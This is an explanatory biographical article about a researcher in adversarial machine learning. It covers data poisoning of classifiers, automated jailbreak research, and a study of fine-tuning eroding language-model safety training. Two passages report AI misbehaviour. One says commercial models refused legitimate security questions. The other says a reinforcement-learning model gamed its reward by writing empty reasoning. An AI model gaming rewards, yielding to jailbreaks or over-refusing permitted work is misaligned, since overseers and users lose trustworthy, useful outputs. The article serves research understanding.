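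Nelson co-wrote *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a book chapter that combined the evasion and poisoning work. The team's attacks succeeded against SVMs with straight and curved boundaries, on tasks that included detecting malicious PDF files, and they published their code and data so that others could repeat the tests. They also repeated the Berkeley group's case for proactive analysis, using the example of spam from 2006 and 2007 that hid its text inside images. Filter designers responded with software to read the text, spammers added visual noise to defeat it, and researchers then trained classifiers on the look of the images. This kind of spam later declined, but Biggio and colleagues did not attribute the decline to the classifiers, since images also cost spammers more to produce and send.

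The chapter also covers attacks on privacy, in which someone tries to learn about the training data from the trained SVM. Nelson worked on a related problem with Christos Dimitrakakis, Aikaterini Mitrokotsa and his Berkeley colleague Benjamin Rubinstein. Their standard was differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Designers usually achieve this by adding random noise.

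Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling*, asked whether Bayesian inference could provide this protection by itself. In Bayesian inference, an analyst assigns a probability to each possible explanation (the prior), then updates these probabilities using the data (the posterior). They proved that, under certain conditions on the prior, an analyst can protect privacy by picking one explanation at random according to the posterior and releasing only that. The random choice replaces the added noise. They also proved limits on how far a change in the data can shift the posterior. This is relevant to poisoning because a method that no single record can influence much is also harder for an attacker to corrupt with a few records.

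### Workshops

Nelson also co-chaired AISec, an annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security held at a major computer security conference, in 2012 and 2013. He and his Berkeley colleagues had presented a paper at the first AISec in 2008. In 2012 he co-organised a workshop on machine learning methods for computer security at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists meet to discuss a single topic, usually for several days.

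### Potsdam and Cagliari

Nelson moved to the University of Potsdam as a postdoctoral researcher in 2013 and joined Google in 2014. Sources disagree about whether he also held a post at Cagliari, Biggio's university. The University of Cagliari announced that he would be a Distinguished Visiting Scholar at its pattern recognition laboratory from 1 to 31 March 2014, while he was still at Potsdam. The author note in the paper by Xiao and colleagues describes him as "currently a postdoctoral researcher" at Cagliari and lists Potsdam among his previous posts. The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists him as a visiting researcher at Cagliari from 2014 to 2021. Cisco's staff biography does not mention Cagliari.

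The month-long visit is the best supported, since the information comes from the university itself. He may also have held a short postdoctoral post there between Potsdam and Google, but the only evidence is the author note. The seven-year affiliation is the least certain. It covers exactly the years he spent at Google, so if it existed, it was probably a loose tie that let him keep working with Biggio's group.

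## What has he done at Google, Robust Intelligence and Cisco?

Nelson has worked in industry since 2014. At Google he built machine learning systems to fight fraud and abuse. He then joined Robust Intelligence, a start-up that tested and protected other companies' AI models. There he studied how further training can undo a language model's safety training. Since Cisco bought the start-up in 2024, he has helped build language models for security analysts.

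### Google

Nelson held two jobs at Google, according to Cisco's staff biography. From 2014 to 2016 he was a software engineer in the fraud detection group, where he built models and designed infrastructure for large-scale machine learning. From 2016 to 2021 he was a senior software engineer on the counter-abuse technology team, where he designed and built a large workflow system, software that runs the stages of machine learning, such as preparing data and training a model, in the right order.

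Both teams faced the kind of opponent he had studied at Berkeley. The biography gives no results for either job, so it is hard to tell how much of his research Google used in its systems.

### Robust Intelligence

Robust Intelligence, which Nelson joined in April 2021, sold software that connected to a customer's AI systems, looked for weaknesses and added protection. The company said in a job advertisement, *Senior Machine Learning Engineer, AI Security*, that the product dealt with both accidental failures and deliberate attacks. It later added a "Generative AI Firewall" for systems that produce text and other content. According to a company press release, its customers included JPMorgan Chase, IBM and the US Department of Defense.

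His job title was principal machine learning engineer, but Robust Intelligence's September 2021 profile of him says he was working on backend engineering. His main task was to make sure the company could deliver its technology reliably to customers. He spent about half the day writing code and documents, and much of the rest in meetings. The profile's title says he was using his adversarial research to improve the company's product, RIME, but the job he described was mostly ordinary software engineering. He was still at Robust Intelligence in 2022, when the paper on poisoning support vector machines won its award.

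In the same interview, Nelson said that there is "a lot of alchemy in machine learning". He meant that the learning process has a scientific basis, but that people often don't fully understand how good the result is relative to their goal. More data will usually improve a system by some measure, but it is harder to tell whether the system has improved in the way its designers wanted or only outperforms its previous version. He also thought that people were "over-reliant on machine learning technologies as a type of magic" and often ignored the limitations.

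The profile calls this an "overfitting" problem, though the word is usually used more narrowly, for a model that matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Nelson's complaint was about what a better score proves, and his own email virus detector's high score is a good example.

Robust Intelligence published these views to promote itself, and some of them appear only in the interviewer's paraphrase. But Nelson had advocated looking for weaknesses before attackers do in his dissertation, long before he had a product to sell, so there is little reason to doubt his sincerity.

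Nelson said he liked machine learning because it can find a reasonable answer to problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. He gave finding the shortest route between two cities as an example of a problem that doesn't need it, because efficient methods already exist.

While at the company he also began to publish on large language models. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with six co-authors, showed that software could automatically find jailbreaks for leading models of the time. Jailbreaks are inputs that make a model produce what its safety training is meant to prevent. The team first released the paper in 2023 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2024.

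### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Most businesses that want a specialised language model fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. The original developer has usually trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Nelson's next project tested whether the model still refuses them after fine-tuning.

He described the results in *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment*. He is the only named author, but he writes throughout about what "our team" did. Cisco's website dates the article 28 May 2024, about four months before Cisco completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence. Robust Intelligence had announced the research in its own press release, so it probably published the article first. The version on Cisco's site advertises Cisco products, which someone must have added later.

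The team started with Meta's Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They chose it because their earlier tests had found its safety training strong. They compared it with three versions that Microsoft researchers had fine-tuned for biomedicine, finance and law. The fine-tuning material was harmless, such as summaries of medical papers and financial news.

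The team gave each model 250 jailbreak prompts from a published collection. They had removed prompts that did not ask for anything harmful and prompts in codes that the models could not read well. They then scored every answer from 0 to 4 on how well the model understood the prompt, how fully it complied, and how harmful the answer was.

| Measure | Original model | Three fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
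| Average understanding | 3.93 | 3.78–3.80 |
| Average compliance | 0.54 | 1.66–1.73 |
| Average harmfulness | 0.10 | 1.05–1.10 |
| Answers scoring above 1 for harmfulness | 1.6% | 26.4–27.6% |

The original model scored slightly higher than the others on understanding the prompts, so its apparent safety was not a result of being too confused to give a harmful answer.

Near the start of the article, Nelson writes that the fine-tuned models were "over 22 times more likely" to produce a harmful response. That is a mistake, though the figure itself is correct as a ratio of odds, which is how he describes it later. The odds are the number of harmful answers divided by the number of other answers:

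(0.264 / 0.736) / (0.016 / 0.984) ≈ 22.

The fine-tuned models were about 17 times as likely as the original model to give a harmful answer. Both this ratio and the odds ratio are imprecise because the original model gave only four harmful answers to 250 prompts (1.6 per cent). If it had given eight, the odds ratio would have been about 11. The effect is still clear, since each fine-tuned model gave at least 66 harmful answers.

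Its cause is less clear. Microsoft's researchers had mixed the specialised texts with general instructions, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The team also tested variants of only one small model, all fine-tuned by the same method.

Nelson hypothesised that safety training makes harmful answers less probable but leaves the model able to produce them. In his explanation, fine-tuning then changes the model's parameters to add new knowledge, and nothing guarantees that the harmful answers stay improbable. He contrasted this with people, who can take a history class without getting worse at maths. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it because it measured only the models' answers.

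*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the user does not intend it. It also found that common, harmless datasets could do this, though less than malicious ones. Nelson's contribution was to show a large effect in specialised models that another company had already published.

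Later research supports his conclusion but adds reason for caution about the numbers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that safety scores can vary surprisingly after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Nelson tested one finished model in each field, so another version with almost the same training might have scored quite differently. Microsoft (2026) found that small amounts of data can shift a model's safety behaviour without making it less useful. A company that checks only whether its new model does its job could therefore miss the damage to its safety.

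Nelson recommended testing models repeatedly, including after fine-tuning and while in use, and adding a separate layer of protection outside the model, where fine-tuning can't affect it. Robust Intelligence sold both, but the advice on testing is sound, and Microsoft likewise tells teams to run safety tests alongside tests of ability. Nelson does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risks from AI, its regulation, or alignment beyond this kind of safety training.

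### Language models for security analysts

An undated Cisco biography describes Nelson as an engineering architect in the company's Security Business Group. His recent papers list him in Cisco's Foundation AI group, most recently in January 2026. Several colleagues from Robust Intelligence moved with him. Five of the seven people who wrote "Tree of Attacks", including Nelson, also worked on Foundation AI's first language model.

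That model is Foundation-Sec-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 3.1. Kassianik and colleagues built it because general models gave security staff limited help. Commercial models often refused legitimate questions about attacks, and clean public data on security was scarce. Serious attackers, however, could afford to train their own models. The group released Foundation-Sec-8B to the public and said that security teams were already testing it or using it for tasks such as summarising alerts, drafting incident reports and identifying attackers' techniques in written reports.

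There are three versions:

| Version | Date | Training | Nelson's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | April 2025 | Llama 3.1, trained further on security texts | 4th of 18 |
| Instruct | August 2025 | The base version, trained to follow instructions and hold conversations | 3rd of 17 |
| Reasoning | January 2026 | The base version, trained to write out its reasoning before answering | 9th of 21 |

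His place in these lists does not show which parts he worked on, so the credit belongs to the group.

For the base version, the group collected more than 4 tebibytes of material from the web and reduced it to about 25 gibibytes of text, or 5.1 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). To find relevant pages, they first searched for about 800 security terms, but this let in too many pages on other subjects. They then trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents that another language model had labelled. Standard quality filters worked poorly because they often discarded good security documents full of code and abbreviations. Kassianik and colleagues also removed duplicates and personal information, but they describe no step for detecting text planted to poison the model, a danger Nelson had studied since his master's thesis.

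The results were mixed. On a test of matching software flaws to their underlying causes, the base version scored 72.0 per cent, compared with 63.0 for the original Llama model and 70.9 for a 70-billion-parameter version. The lead over the larger model is within normal variation between runs. On multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods, it scored 66.2 per cent, slightly below the larger model's 67.8. It was 7 and 11 points behind the larger model on two tests of broader security knowledge, where the extra training had brought no improvement. Its general knowledge score fell by 2.4 points.

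A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it makes a poor assistant. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group made an instruction-following version by training the base model on examples of instructions and good responses, then on people's preferences between answers. The group avoided teaching it new security facts at this stage because earlier research suggested that doing so makes a model more likely to invent things.

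This version scored 69.2 per cent at identifying the causes of flaws, compared with 62.3 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It also did much better than the ordinary Llama assistant of the same size on a test of which answers people prefer. But it scored below that assistant on four of the six security tests, so its strengths were in threat intelligence more than in security as a whole.

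Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the reasoning version in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*. They started from the base version and trained it in two stages. They say the base version had learned from 8 billion tokens of security text, but the original report gives 5.1 billion, and they do not explain the difference. In the first stage, they trained it on about two million examples of written reasoning generated with a Google model. More than a quarter of the examples concerned cybersecurity, and about a third were mathematics and coding.

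The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The model wrote five answers to each question, and a program rewarded the correct ones. Since the program checked only the final answer, the model learned to skip the reasoning and write something empty or meaningless, such as the single word "No", before giving the right answer. This closely resembles the problem Nelson had described in 2021, since the score improved while the model failed to learn what its designers wanted. The group added a penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. That restored the written reasoning, but the penalty checks only its form, so it can't ensure that the reasoning is sound.

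Yang and colleagues compared the finished model with much larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Test | Foundation-Sec reasoning version | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence questions | 69.1% | 69.2% | 81.9% |
| Causes of software flaws | 75.3% | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| Causes of more recent flaws | 70.4% | 60.7% | 70.1% |
| Threat-intelligence questions that need several steps | 41.1% | 50.7% | 64.3% |
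| Broad security knowledge (SecBench) | 72.5% | 84.2% | 88.8% |

The first row shows the group's best-known result, in which the model almost exactly matched one nearly nine times its size. Its strength is finding the causes of flaws. It did this well even for recent flaws that the group had chosen because the model had not seen them, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the score. However, it beat the larger Llama model on only three of the ten security tests. It was also weak on questions that need several steps, which is disappointing for a model trained to reason. Its score on those questions fell from 44.0 to 41.1 per cent during reinforcement learning, though the drop may be due to chance because the test has only 200 questions.

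The group also tested the models on 400 harmful requests. Much of the reasoning version's safety came from its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. It refused or safely handled 93 per cent of the requests with a suitable system prompt and 54.25 per cent without one, compared with 62.75 per cent for the ordinary Llama assistant. Anyone who downloads the model can change or delete the system prompt.

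Adding Llama Guard, a separate filter that checks both requests and answers, raised the figure to 98.25 per cent. Weerawardhena and colleagues had already recommended such a filter for the instruction-following version, much as Nelson had advised in 2024. They had not trained that version to resist jailbreaks, and their test used simple harmful requests. Its score of 92 per cent without the filter is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle the prompts in Nelson's fine-tuning experiment.
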